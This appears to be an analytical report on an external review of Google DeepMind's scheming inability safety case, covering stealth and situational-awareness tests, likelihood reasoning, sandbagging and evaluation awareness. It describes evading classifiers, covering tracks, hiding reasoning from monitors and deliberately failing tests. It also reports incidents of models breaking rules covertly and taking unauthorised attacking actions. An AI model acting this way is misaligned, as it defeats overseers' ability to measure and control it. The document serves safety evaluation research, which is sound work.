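Google DeepMind's diagram lists "expert consensus" as the evidence for the claim that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness. The reviewers read the five works cited in this part of the case and found no consensus on how much awareness is necessary.

Two of the works address whether situational awareness is necessary. A 2022 essay by the researcher Ajeya Cotra describes how a model could develop misaligned goals during training and deceive its overseers by reasoning about how they train and use it. The reviewers accept the essay as support for the view that deliberate scheming requires some situational awareness, but it does not establish how much is needed.

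The other is a 2024 paper by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, who also treat situational awareness as important for deception but describe failures that do not require it. These include reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that works in training but is wrong in new situations. The reviewers object that Google DeepMind cites the paper for its point about deception but leaves out these other failures.

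Phuong and colleagues cite the remaining three works to show that researchers disagree about what kind of situational awareness matters, and how much. Two mainly measure situational awareness and find that it seems to increase with model size. The third, an earlier Google DeepMind paper, comes closest to addressing the question because it considers whether models can use knowledge about themselves to achieve a goal, but it only partly supports a threshold.

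The review's objections count more against the word "basic" than against the general idea that a schemer must know something about its situation. To refute the general idea, a critic would have to describe a model that plans around its overseers without knowing anything about them. The reviewers instead point out that an agent with a leaked password or far too much access could do harm without having to work out where it is. This is a real danger, but an agent that causes harm this way is not necessarily scheming.

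### Harm with and without scheming

Whether such examples count against Google DeepMind's claim depends on whether one takes the narrow version in its text, about harm through scheming, or the broad version in its diagram. The diagram's wording is also stronger, stating that the model "could not" cause such harm, while the abstract describes the models as "almost certainly incapable" of it.

The reviewers' findings on their four risk pathways show how much the difference matters:

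| Pathway | Is stealth necessary? | Is situational awareness necessary? | Does it involve scheming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned model weakens safeguards, and a later model exploits this | Generally not | Probably | Yes |
| Staff rely on AI until they no longer understand their own systems | No | No | Not necessarily |
| A misaligned model causes harm directly | Less than Google DeepMind assumes | Less than Google DeepMind assumes | Yes |
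| An employee gives a model too much access by mistake | No, but it helps | No, but it helps | Not necessarily |

The pathways that begin with over-reliance or an employee's mistake are serious objections to the claim in the diagram. An AI agent that is not misaligned could make a change to a cloud service's settings that passes review and causes a costly outage. No result on a stealth test would rule this out. But if Google DeepMind meant only harm through scheming, these pathways are outside the scope of its safety case.

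For the narrower claim, the necessity premise is partly true by definition. Scheming is covert and strategic, so a model cannot scheme without some ability to avoid notice and some understanding of its situation. The definition does not specify how much of either it needs. The reviewers' analysis of weakened safeguards is the most relevant to this question. They argue that AI agents could produce flawed code too quickly for people to check reliably, so a model would hardly have to hide the flaws.

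This argument is about a possible future workplace, and the reviewers have no measurements to support it. They rate the pathway's plausibility as low to moderate but rising. Google DeepMind argues that severe harm through scheming requires top human-level stealth. One credible pathway that requires less is enough to put that claim in doubt, even if it is unlikely.

The reviewers suggest two ways to remove the mismatch. Google DeepMind could add "through scheming" and a description of the setting to its top-level claim, or it could add arguments about the other routes to harm. The first option is easy, but someone deciding whether to deploy the model would then need other safety cases to cover what this one leaves out. In a separate paper, the company names mistakes and interactions between multiple AI agents as sources of risk, and the reviewers found that its safety framework covers neither.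 Keeping the broad claim and relying on oversight to prevent the remaining harms would not fix the mismatch, because the case has not shown that oversight is good enough.

### Replacing the comparison with a measurement

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* shows a possible repair. It describes a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp defines unacceptable harm from its Gemini-based coding agent as a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. By this definition, people under ordinary oversight can clearly cause unacceptable harm, since one programmer's mistake in a robot's software could kill a worker.

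The team began with Google DeepMind's argument but dropped the assumption that oversight works as well on AI as on people. It objected that the assumption contained no number, so no measurement could support or undermine it. The team had not proved the assumption false.

The team replaced it with a claim that RobotCorp's checks will catch at least a certain share of harmful changes, without raising more false alarms than its developers can handle. To test this, RobotCorp would plant harmful changes in its own code and count how many the checks caught. The claim assumes an opponent that codes at least as well as the company's best reviewer, knows the whole review process and can spread an attack over many changes. It also assumes that the opponent cannot alter the systems that do the checking.

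This version puts every change through the checks and also uses software to examine the agent's changes together, in case several harmless-looking ones add up to an attack. It does not depend on the agent being less stealthy than the best humans, or on a reviewer being able to outwit the agent. Four of the ten defeaters the team had recorded against the oversight argument no longer apply, because all four were objections to the idea that a human reviewer can beat the agent.

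The team plans to drop the inability claims from its safety case. It expects such claims to fail for the most capable models anyway, and cites a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent showed both stealth and situational awareness. Once a model has both abilities, the inability argument fails whether or not severe harm requires them.

RobotCorp's new claim is still unsupported, because the team has not decided what share of harmful changes the checks must catch and has not run the tests. But the tests could show that the claim is false, which was not possible with the comparison to employees.

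## Do the test tasks represent deployment?

Even if severe harm requires stealth and situational awareness, Google DeepMind still has to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks one of them. Phuong and colleagues support this with 16 tests, five for stealth and eleven for situational awareness. They assume a model that fails these tests also lacks the stealth or situational awareness it would need to cause severe harm in deployment.

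Suppose a parent wants to know whether a two-year-old can get at the medicine in a kitchen cupboard. The parent gives her three screw-top jars, she opens none, and the parent decides that the medicine is safe where it is. This conclusion depends on three assumptions. Opening a jar must take the same skill as opening the medicine bottle. The girl must have been unable to open the jars, not just bored with them. The result must also hold in the kitchen, where she has a chair to climb on and an older brother who might help her.

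*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* examines the same three links, which it calls proxy validity (the task measures the ability), benchmark performance (the model really does badly on the task) and transfer (the result carries over to deployment).

### The sixteen tests

In the stealth tests, the testers give the model a devious goal and check whether it can achieve the goal without raising suspicion. This measures whether a model can act covertly when told to, not whether it would do so without being told.

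| Stealth test | What the model has to do | What the result shows about stealth, according to the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Cover Your Tracks | Find an opportunity for subversion, take it, and alter or delete the traces | A good deal |
| Classifier Evasion | Word forbidden content so that an automatic monitor does not flag it | A good deal |
| Strategic Rule Breaking | Resolve as many customer support tickets as possible by breaking the rules without being caught | Less, because the task also takes planning and exploration |
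| Oversight Pattern | As the name suggests, work out when the overseer is watching | Little |
| Decision Sabotage | Sway a person's decision without detection | Little, because persuasiveness or time pressure could explain the result |

Only two of the five tests therefore give the safety case real support. The reviewers go further in their counter-case and count Oversight Pattern and Decision Sabotage as weak evidence against Google DeepMind's claim.

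The situational awareness tests mostly put the model in charge of a Linux computer and give it a task that it initially cannot complete. In one of them, Max Tokens, the task requires more text than a setting allows the model to produce at a time. The model can succeed only by noticing the limit and changing the setting in its own configuration file. The reviewers found that nine of the eleven tests have this structure. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and finding information in log files.

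Google DeepMind has since run the tests on newer models. Its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that reasons for longer, solved three of the eleven awareness tests and one of the four stealth tests. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives the same two scores for an early version of Gemini 3 Pro. These scores do not apply to later models, such as the one in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

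The company ran only four stealth tests because it left out a fifth that earlier models had solved, and assumed that Deep Think would solve it too. By elimination, the omitted test was Decision Sabotage. If it is counted as solved, Deep Think's score on the original set would be two out of five.

### What a failed task measures

A test is good evidence of inability if it measures a skill that someone needs in order to cause the harm. Google DeepMind uses this reasoning for its multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry. They test knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for an attack, so a low score is reassuring, but a high score is only weak evidence of danger.

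The stealth tests fit this reasoning less well. Cover Your Tracks is realistic because it requires a combination of skills, but some kinds of sabotage do not require all of them. A model that disguises a software fault as an honest mistake has no traces to delete. It could fail Cover Your Tracks and still get the fault past a code reviewer.

Strategic Rule Breaking has a different weakness. A model could fail it because it is bad at hiding, but also because it is bad at planning or at handling support tickets. Poor planning or ticket handling might keep the model harmless for now. But if the next version plans better, its stealth score could rise suddenly even though it is no better at hiding.

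The gap between task and ability is wider for situational awareness. Google DeepMind defines it as knowing facts about language models and their deployment, using those facts to achieve something, and seeking new information. The reviewers object that the tests mainly measure one narrow form of this, which is whether the model can remove an obstacle in its own settings. A model might have accurate information about where it is running and who oversees it, yet fail because it stops too early or uses its tools badly.

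A transcript from the tests of Gemini 3 Pro shows how this can happen. The model had to solve problems with a calculator that gave wrong answers. It noticed the fault and considered repairing the calculator, but reasoned that it should probably use it as it was, because a later check might depend on it. A model that leaves the calculator alone for this reason fails the test, even though the test was designed to check whether it would notice the fault, and it did.

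Google DeepMind can already separate noticing the limit from acting on it, using its easier version of Max Tokens, in which the prompt tells the model to edit the configuration file. If a model can edit the file when told to but never does so on its own, it probably fails to notice the limit or to think of the solution. If it fails both versions, the test shows little about awareness, because the model may be bad at editing files. The company mentions the easier version in an appendix but does not report its results.

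### How badly the models really do

The stealth tests use human performance as the baseline for judging whether a model's score is bad. Phuong and colleagues listed their few, noisy human results as a weakness and advised taking them "with a pinch of salt". They also called some of their pass thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

The safety case claims that the model is less stealthy than the best humans. If the model does much worse than a few ordinary volunteers, it almost certainly does worse than the best humans too, so the small number of people matters little in that case. A poor baseline becomes a problem when a model catches up with it. According to Google DeepMind, Deep Think matched human performance on Strategic Rule Breaking and approached it on Cover Your Tracks, one of the two tests the reviewers consider most informative. Whether that is close to "top human-level" depends on how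 good those particular people were.

Google DeepMind has also used the same tests to support a different claim. Its safety framework at the time included a threshold called Instrumental Reasoning Level 1. Roughly, a model reaches it when it has enough situational awareness, and is good enough at getting around "basic oversight mechanisms", that the company can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control. The company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached this level, partly because of its stealth scores. But getting around basic oversight takes much less skill than matching the best humans. A comparison with humans that is good enough for the safety case may therefore be no use for the framework, which requires a comparison with the oversight itself.

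For situational awareness, it also matters how often a model has to succeed before it passes. Suppose that a model notices and removes a restriction in only one session out of ten. A tester might reasonably record a failure. But over 20 independent sessions, the chance that it succeeds at least once is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%.

A low success rate is less reassuring for awareness than for stealth, because a failed attempt at stealth may alert the overseers, whereas they get no warning from a session in which the model notices nothing. In its cybersecurity tests, Google DeepMind cautiously counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds in any of its attempts (75 for Gemini 3 Pro).

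All of this assumes that the model was trying. If it underperformed deliberately, low scores say little about its ability.

### Eleven tests or three?

A test result's likelihood ratio is the factor by which the result multiplies the odds that a claim is true. An invented example shows why the number of distinct tests matters so much.

Suppose 90% of models without situational awareness fail a task, and 45% of models with it fail. A model that lacks the ability is then twice as likely to fail, so the likelihood ratio for a failure is 2. Someone who began with even odds that a model lacks the ability should put the odds at 2 to 1 after seeing it fail.

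If tests are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Eleven failures would multiply the odds by

2^11 = 2,048,

which turns even odds into a probability of about 99.95% that the model lacks the ability. Three failures would multiply the odds by only

2^3 = 8,

which gives a probability of about 89%.

The reviewers count about three truly distinct awareness tests. The nine configuration tests are not independent, because whatever makes an aware model fail one is likely to make it fail the rest. For example, an aware model that never opens its configuration file will fail all nine. Once a model has failed one test, it is almost as likely to fail the other eight if it is aware as if it is unaware, so those failures have likelihood ratios close to 1. The tests are not identical, so nine failures are somewhat stronger evidence of unawareness than one, but far less than nine times as strong.

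Successes also count. With the same invented figures, a model without situational awareness solves a task 10% of the time and a model with it 55% of the time, so each success multiplies the odds by 0.10 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.18. Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro each solved three tests out of eleven. Even if all eleven were independent, the combined effect would be

2^8 × 0.18^3 ≈ 1.5.

The results would then be almost useless as evidence of inability, although the model failed most of the tests.

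That conclusion depends heavily on the figures. If models without the ability fail 75% of the time and models with it fail 37.5% of the time, the likelihood ratio for a failure is still 2, but a success now multiplies the odds by 0.4. The combined effect rises from about 1.5 to about 16. Nobody has measured these rates, because nobody has a collection of models known to have or lack situational awareness, so the reviewers had good reason to keep to verbal ratings.

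The arithmetic can still help a developer decide which tests to add. A tenth configuration test would barely change the odds. A single test of a different kind, such as whether the model can infer from a series of work emails who reviews its code, could easily change them more than all the configuration tests after the first.

### From the tests to the company

These are the reviewers' ratings of how well the evidence supports each link for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

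| Link | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks measure the ability | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does badly on the tasks | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability that matters in deployment | Weak | Weak |

The safety case depends on the bottom row. Google DeepMind's argument requires only that the model lack one of the two abilities, but this helps less than it might because both results share a weakness. The tests mostly examine the bare language model, and the tools and memory it would have in deployment could add to both abilities.

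The test settings also differ from deployment. Phuong and colleagues worry about sabotage of software, research and decisions inside an AI company, but one of their stealth tests takes place in a customer support department. They acknowledge that their stealth tests might be too hard or too specific, and might not generalise to sabotage of code or research. A test that is too hard is dangerous in an inability argument because a model capable of sabotage will fail it. The awareness tests mostly last a single session, whereas an employee's assistant might work on the same project for months.

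Even so, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes the failures as real evidence that models do not reliably find and exploit hidden restrictions in these tasks. A developer could defend that claim fairly well, but would find it harder to justify the further conclusion that "this model could not cause severe harm".

The step now matters for release decisions as well as for published arguments. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind replied that the model was still "very unlikely" to cause severe harm in the real world, because it was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. The company used low test scores to set aside a worrying finding about the model's behaviour, and its argument fails if those scores do not reflect what the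 model can do in deployment.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) turns this reasoning into a general rule. It treats the risk from a model that reaches none of the company's capability thresholds as acceptable, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. One of the thresholds concerns stealth and situational awareness. The framework partly addresses the problem of transfer, since the company intends to test models with the kind of scaffold and computing power that people are likely to give them. It does not explain how a tester would know that the test tasks resemble the work models do in deployment.

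### How well tests have predicted behaviour

The best way to check the assumption would be to compare models' scores on scheming tests with how much they scheme in deployment. Nobody can do this yet, because confirmed cases in deployment are rare and successful scheming would not appear in the records. Recent results from neighbouring fields give some idea of how far to trust the scores.

Cybersecurity offers the clearest example. Google DeepMind had 12 hard challenges that each tested one step of an attack, such as writing a program that exploits a known weakness. Gemini 2.5 models solved six of them, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, two of them by an unintended shortcut. By then the company had also prepared a more realistic set of 13 challenges that each simulate a whole attack, and Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them.

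So the same model looked almost fully capable on one set of tests and incapable on the other, which shows that a score can depend more on the choice of tasks than on the model. The simpler tests made the model look more dangerous than it was, which is the safer kind of error. The opposite error, where a model fails the tests but succeeds in use, would undermine an inability argument.

Tests of manipulation show a similar gap. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also ran a study with 610 people to see whether conversations with the models changed what they believed or did. Both models were more effective than flashcards on most measures, but the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. Counting manipulative techniques would have suggested that the newer model was more dangerous, but the study of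 the models' effects on people did not confirm this.

A third comparison bears directly on scheming. Gemini 3 Pro did not consistently improve on Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for stealth and situational awareness, and often did worse. Outside testers found it better at sabotaging AI research than earlier Gemini models. They still thought it unlikely that the model could cause a catastrophe by itself, since it did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage. The two sets of tests therefore support the same verdict but show different trends. Sabotaging research takes research skill as well as stealth, so a model that gains such skill could become more dangerous while its scores on Google DeepMind's 15 remaining tests stay flat, and a developer who watched only those scores would miss the change.

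A little evidence from real use comes from a forum post, *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, which documents a case in an official tutorial. Gemini 3 covertly broke an explicit rule that it treated as conflicting with being helpful, and nobody noticed at the time. The post treats the case as a milder behavior related to scheming and examines it for the two abilities in Google DeepMind's argument. This is one example, which somebody wrote about because it was striking, and the model needed little skill to escape notice if no one was checking. The case does not refute the test results, but it suggests that a model can need far less stealth in practice than it needs to pass Cover Your Tracks.

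Google DeepMind describes model tests for biological weapons as "highly uncertain proxies for actual harm", particularly where an attacker needs practical laboratory skills. It therefore also considered early results from a randomised trial in which novices did physical laboratory work, some with help from AI models and some with only the internet. Such a trial directly checks whether test results carry over to real use, because it measures what people achieve rather than what a model can answer. A trial with volunteers can't show whether a model schemes, but a company could adapt RobotCorp's test of planted changes by having the model try to get harmful changes past the real reviewers.

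### Three billion trials

The reviewers also raise an objection that would apply to any set of tests. Systems that could cause severe harm typically need a demonstrated failure probability of around one in a billion, and no known method can demonstrate this by black-box testing alone, which means observing a system's behaviour without examining how it works inside.

The limit comes from simple statistics. Suppose that a system has a probability p of failing in each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that p is below some limit, one needs enough trials that a system at the limit would get through them all without failing only 5% of the time:

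(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

In a test of inability, a "failure" means that the model succeeds at the dangerous task. The table gives the highest success rate that remains plausible after n trials with no successes.

| Trials without a success | Upper limit on the success rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 11 | 24% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

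Gemini 3 Pro had 50 attempts at each stealth and awareness test. If it failed all 50 attempts at a test, its success rate on that task is probably below about 6%. But repeated attempts at one task provide little evidence about other tasks. A conclusion about all the situations the model might meet in deployment depends on how many different situations the tests cover. A model that failed in every tested situation might still succeed in almost a quarter of real situations if the tests covered eleven, and in more than half if they covered three.

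Even these limits require the tests to be a random sample of real situations, and Google DeepMind's tasks are not, because its researchers invented them. More attempts at the same tasks would not fix this, because the tasks themselves would still not be a random sample.

Running a ten-minute test three billion times on 10,000 computers would take almost six years, and by then the model would be long out of date. Even with enough computing power, testers would still need three billion realistic and independent situations.

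The figure of one in a billion is best known from aviation, where it usually means the chance of a catastrophic failure per hour of flight. It probably doesn't suit a claim about what a model can do. An aircraft part that works today may break tomorrow, so engineers need to know how often it breaks. An ability is more stable. If a man can't read any of ten ordinary Russian sentences, we can conclude that he can't read Russian without showing him three billion more. Ten are enough because they are typical and because reading any one of them takes much the same skill as reading the others. An inability argument about AI could likewise rest on a modest number of tests if it showed that the same was true of its tasks. The reviewers rated this link between task and ability as moderately supported for stealth and weakly supported for situational awareness.

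The figure also means little until someone specifies whether it applies to each task, each year of operation, or something else. If each task given to an AI agent has a one in a billion chance of leading to severe harm, and a company gives its agents a million tasks a day, the company should expect a severe harm about every 2.7 years, so a standard that seemed impossibly strict would be too lax. If the figure applied to each year of operation instead, it would be a hundred times stricter than the one in ten million that Buhl and colleagues used in their illustrative case.

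A model would also have to be misaligned before it could scheme. Google DeepMind claims safety "even if" the model is misaligned, so its argument does not use the chance that the model is aligned. A broader argument could combine that chance with imperfect evidence of inability and measured evidence about oversight, so that no single part would have to establish an extreme probability. Engineers support claims about rare aircraft failures in much the same way, using design analysis, operating experience and checks on how the system was built, as well as tests. The reviewers' complaint that Google DeepMind relies almost entirely on one kind of evidence therefore holds even if one rejects the one-in-a-billion standard.

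## Do the tests show all that the model can do?

Google DeepMind treats Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures on its tests as evidence that the model can't do the tasks. But a model can also fail on purpose, or because the testers gave it poor tools or too few attempts. The safety case therefore assumes that the model performed close to its best.

Test results for AI models are lower bounds on what the models can do. Similarly, a runner who finishes a mile in six minutes might be able to run it in five with better shoes, or if she weren't saving her strength for a later race. An inability argument needs an upper bound, which means a reason to believe that the model can't do much better than it did in the tests, whoever uses it and whatever it is trying to achieve.

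In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the reviewers credit Phuong and colleagues with noting that the results could be too low because of poor scaffolds, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test) or evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is in a test). The reviewers object that DeepMind relied on the results anyway, without giving a reason to rule out sandbagging or using any technique to prevent it.

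### Getting the best out of a model

Elicitation is testers' effort to get a model to show its full ability. Balesni and colleagues recommend using the best available scaffold, correcting the model's mistakes over several rounds, and fine-tuning it on correct solutions. Even thorough elicitation can become outdated, because people keep finding better techniques and can apply them to a model already in use. A developer therefore has to get test results close to the model's full ability or estimate how far short they fall.

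Running a model many times can raise its performance a lot. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, the majority of 101 independent answers will be correct about 98% of the time. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) suggests that an expensive scaffold, such as one that takes a vote among 1,000 attempts, might make Claude Opus 4 reliable at many hour-long software tasks. Anthropic had found the model unreliable on tasks that take more than tens of minutes.

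METR rated this a minor issue. Such a scaffold would be impractical, and hour-long tasks are still far easier than the work sabotage would require. Anthropic's bound had a large safety margin, so it could be somewhat wrong without affecting the conclusion. A model close to the danger threshold has no such margin, so its developer needs a much more accurate estimate.

Sometimes a developer can tell that elicitation has failed. Anthropic tested whether its later model Claude Opus 4.6 could misbehave so rarely that testers would miss it, and the model scored low. According to METR's March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic judged the model "clearly under-elicited" and put no confidence in the result. A less careful developer might have reported the same score as evidence of safety.

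Refusals also lower a score without showing any lack of ability. The forum commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* quotes OpenAI's solution of counting refusals as successes. If a model solves 40 tasks out of 100, refuses 25 and fails 35, its adjusted score is 65%. OpenAI calls this a conservative upper bound. The adjustment works for open refusals, but a model that fails while pretending to try would still score too low.

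### The circularity objection

A father wants to know whether his daughter can lie convincingly, so he asks her to fool him about which hand holds a coin. She giggles and gives herself away. She may be a bad liar, or she may be good enough to fake being a bad one. The test reassures the father only if he already believes she can't lie well.

The reviewers make the same objection to Google DeepMind's tests. They argue that a model with even modest strategic awareness would have the means and the incentive to do badly on tests designed to detect that awareness. Anyone who trusts a low score has to assume that the model lacks this awareness, which is what the score was supposed to show.

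Balesni and colleagues conceded the point in a footnote in 2024. They suggest that a developer could argue that a model is incapable of sandbagging, but not when the test is for an ability that sandbagging itself requires. A hacking test does not have this problem, because a developer can first show that the model is incapable of scheming and then trust its hacking score. Developers need some other reason to trust the tests for scheming.

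Google DeepMind also can't answer the objection by arguing that the model is aligned, because its safety case is meant to hold even if the model is misaligned.

The objection has less force if a model that could sandbag probably wouldn't. The previous section's invented figures show how small that chance must be. They were failure rates of 90% for models without situational awareness and 45% for models with it, which gave eleven independent failures a likelihood ratio of 2,048. Now let *s* be the chance that a model with situational awareness deliberately fails all eleven tests. The likelihood ratio becomes

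0.9^11 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.45^11).

| Chance that an aware model fails on purpose (*s*) | Likelihood ratio of eleven failures | Probability that the model lacks awareness, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,048 | 99.95% |
| 1% | 31 | 97% |
| 5% | 6.3 | 86% |
| 50% | 0.63 | 39% |

A 5% chance of sandbagging removes almost all the value of the eleven tests. Adding more tests can't restore it, because the likelihood ratio can never exceed 1 ÷ *s*, which is 20 in this case. In the last row, the failures are slight evidence that the model *has* the ability, because an honest model without awareness would probably pass at least one test by luck, but a sandbagging model fails them all.

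The developer therefore needs independent evidence that *s* is small. One reason to expect a small *s* is that sandbagging probably takes more than basic situational awareness. Besides noticing the restriction in one of Google DeepMind's tests, a model would have to recognise what the test is for and work out that a low score serves its goals. A model that had only just acquired basic awareness would probably try its best and pass.

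The objection is therefore strongest for models well above the threshold. It is also stronger for stealth than for situational awareness, because a model that can convincingly fake a failure is already being stealthy.

### Evidence that could break the circle

Training a model on the test tasks is the main proposal for preventing sandbagging. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples of excellent performance, then tests it on new tasks of exactly the same kind. A model that has learned to do the training tasks well should find it very hard to pretend that it can't do the new ones. Balesni and colleagues list several assumptions behind this method:

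- The model can't resist the training. Resisting it would require a model to manipulate how training changes it, which may be far beyond current systems.
- The examples are at least as good as the model's own best work. If they come from a model that was itself sandbagging, the training teaches mediocrity.
- The examples suit the model's strengths. A model that solves physics problems best by running simulations may do worse after training on pencil-and-paper derivations.
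- The new tasks really are of the same kind. In a task with many steps, the model's own actions can lead it into situations unlike any of the examples, and it might notice the difference and start sandbagging again.

The last assumption is a problem for Google DeepMind, because most of its awareness tests have the model work through several steps on a computer. Fine-tuning can also teach the model a skill it did not have before, so a success afterwards is hard to interpret. But a failure after good training is much better evidence that the model lacks the skill than a failure without it.

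Comparing a model with weaker ones is another source of evidence. If abilities grow gradually, some earlier model should have had enough situational awareness to pass the tests but not enough to fail them on purpose. Developers who test regularly would see scores rise as models improve. Balesni and colleagues advise them to investigate if a larger model's score then drops or stops rising.

Google DeepMind's own results show why this advice is hard to apply. Gemini 3 Pro often did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the stealth and awareness tests, a pattern that should prompt an investigation. But the pattern could also come from noise or a difference in working style, such as the newer model leaving a faulty calculator alone.

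The method also requires the models to differ only in their size and the computing power used. Commercial models rarely do, since developers also change their training methods. When Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 to have similar alignment, METR replied, partly on the basis of confidential information, that the changes might be too large for this argument to give strong assurance. That dispute was about the models' goals, but a comparison of their abilities would face the same difficulty.

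A developer can also look for signs of sandbagging in the model's chain of thought, the text in which many models work through a problem before they answer. According to Balesni and colleagues, monitoring this text works if the model can scheme only by reasoning about it openly. It is much harder to rely on monitoring if the model can disguise such reasoning, and in 2024 they considered it impossible if the model could scheme without writing anything down.

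How a company trains a model affects how far anyone can trust the model's chain of thought. If training penalizes a model for writing about cheating, the model may stop cheating, or it may only stop writing about it. Anthropic initially told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the reviewed models' chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

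Evidence from inside the model would avoid this problem. A probe is a small program that reads a model's internal activity and detects patterns in it, such as an intention to refuse. OpenAI already uses probes to identify refusals, and it can check whether they work because refusals are easy to recognise. A probe for sandbagging would have to be checked on models known to sandbag. A probe that worked on models trained to sandbag might still miss a model that had learned to do so on its own. Balesni and colleagues called their own proposal for probes speculative. The reviewers fault Google DeepMind for not examining the model's internals at all, but in 2025 no established method could have settled the question.

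### Is sandbagging difficult or pointless?

Anthropic's 2025 risk report did address sandbagging. It argued that sandbagging would be very difficult for Opus 4 because the company had trained it hard for reliable performance. It also argued that a misaligned model would rarely benefit from sandbagging on general ability, because people give an unreliable model less work and less access.

METR disputed both arguments. Anthropic had not described the training, and if that training consisted mainly of short tasks, the model might still be able to sandbag on long ones. A misaligned model might also have a motive to hide its abilities, either to avoid detection or to mislead researchers about the longer-term trend while it waited for a better opportunity.

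Anthropic's argument about motive is plausible for a model that pretends to be bad at everything, since such a model would be useless to its owner. It is much weaker for a model that deliberately fails only tests of dangerous abilities. Few companies would use a coding assistant less because it was bad at hiding its actions, so a misaligned model would lose almost nothing by failing Google DeepMind's stealth tests.

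METR rated both disagreements as minor and agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was low. It took evaluation awareness more seriously. Anthropic had argued that the model could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and therefore could not distort the alignment assessment (the company's tests for harmful goals) without leaving signs. METR replied that recognising a test might be a simple task, which a model could learn during training and do without needing to write down its reasoning.

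METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had observed the model sandbagging at any point in its training, and that METR's access was good enough to elicit the model's best performance. Anthropic answered, but the answers are confidential. METR could interview only one employee to check the answers, and found no substantial inconsistencies. Outside readers therefore know which assumptions METR asked about, but not whether Anthropic confirmed each one.

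### A survey as an upper bound

In its March 2026 review, METR again agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe through misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It had two major objections to the reasoning. The first was that the model could probably recognise the artificial scenarios in the alignment assessment, so its good behaviour there was uninformative unless Anthropic studied how that recognition affected the model. METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from such an assessment.

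The second objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence for an upper bound on what the model could do by itself. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. But three had originally answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after the company followed up with them.

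The follow-up may have corrected misunderstandings of the question, but METR worried that it had pressured people to change their answers, and could not tell how much because Anthropic had not described the process in detail. Even if nobody felt any pressure, following up only with those who gave the worrying answer is biased, because some of the other eleven might also have changed their minds if asked again.

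METR recommended tests that could actually set an upper bound, which it thought were still feasible. It also recommended fine-tuning the model to find out how well it could disguise misaligned reasoning. METR said it would have been less confident in the overall conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A developer can't use such evidence to justify the initial release.

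### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness has since become a more pressing problem. In October 2025, Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown it in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, especially in strange scenarios. Anthropic maintained that the model was safe, but called the finding an urgent sign that its tests needed to be more realistic.

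Apollo Research, which tests AI models, drew a stronger conclusion about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It wrote that because of the model's evaluation awareness, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". The online publication Transformer, which quoted this, added that Astra mentioned much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, that it was being tested. Astra also writes down less of its reasoning, so it may recognise tests even more often than its transcripts show. By December, OpenAI was saying that its newer models could often tell when they were being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

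Two tests comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol gave opposite results. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when facing a difficult or impossible task, while Astra never did. But UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings can be correct, since the scenarios differed. OpenAI later added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

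An incident at the UK AI Security Institute shows that a model's beliefs about being tested can also be wrong. In July 2026 the institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 real internet access during a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run it tried to get malicious code into a real software project, and wrongly described the people it was targeting as simulated. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

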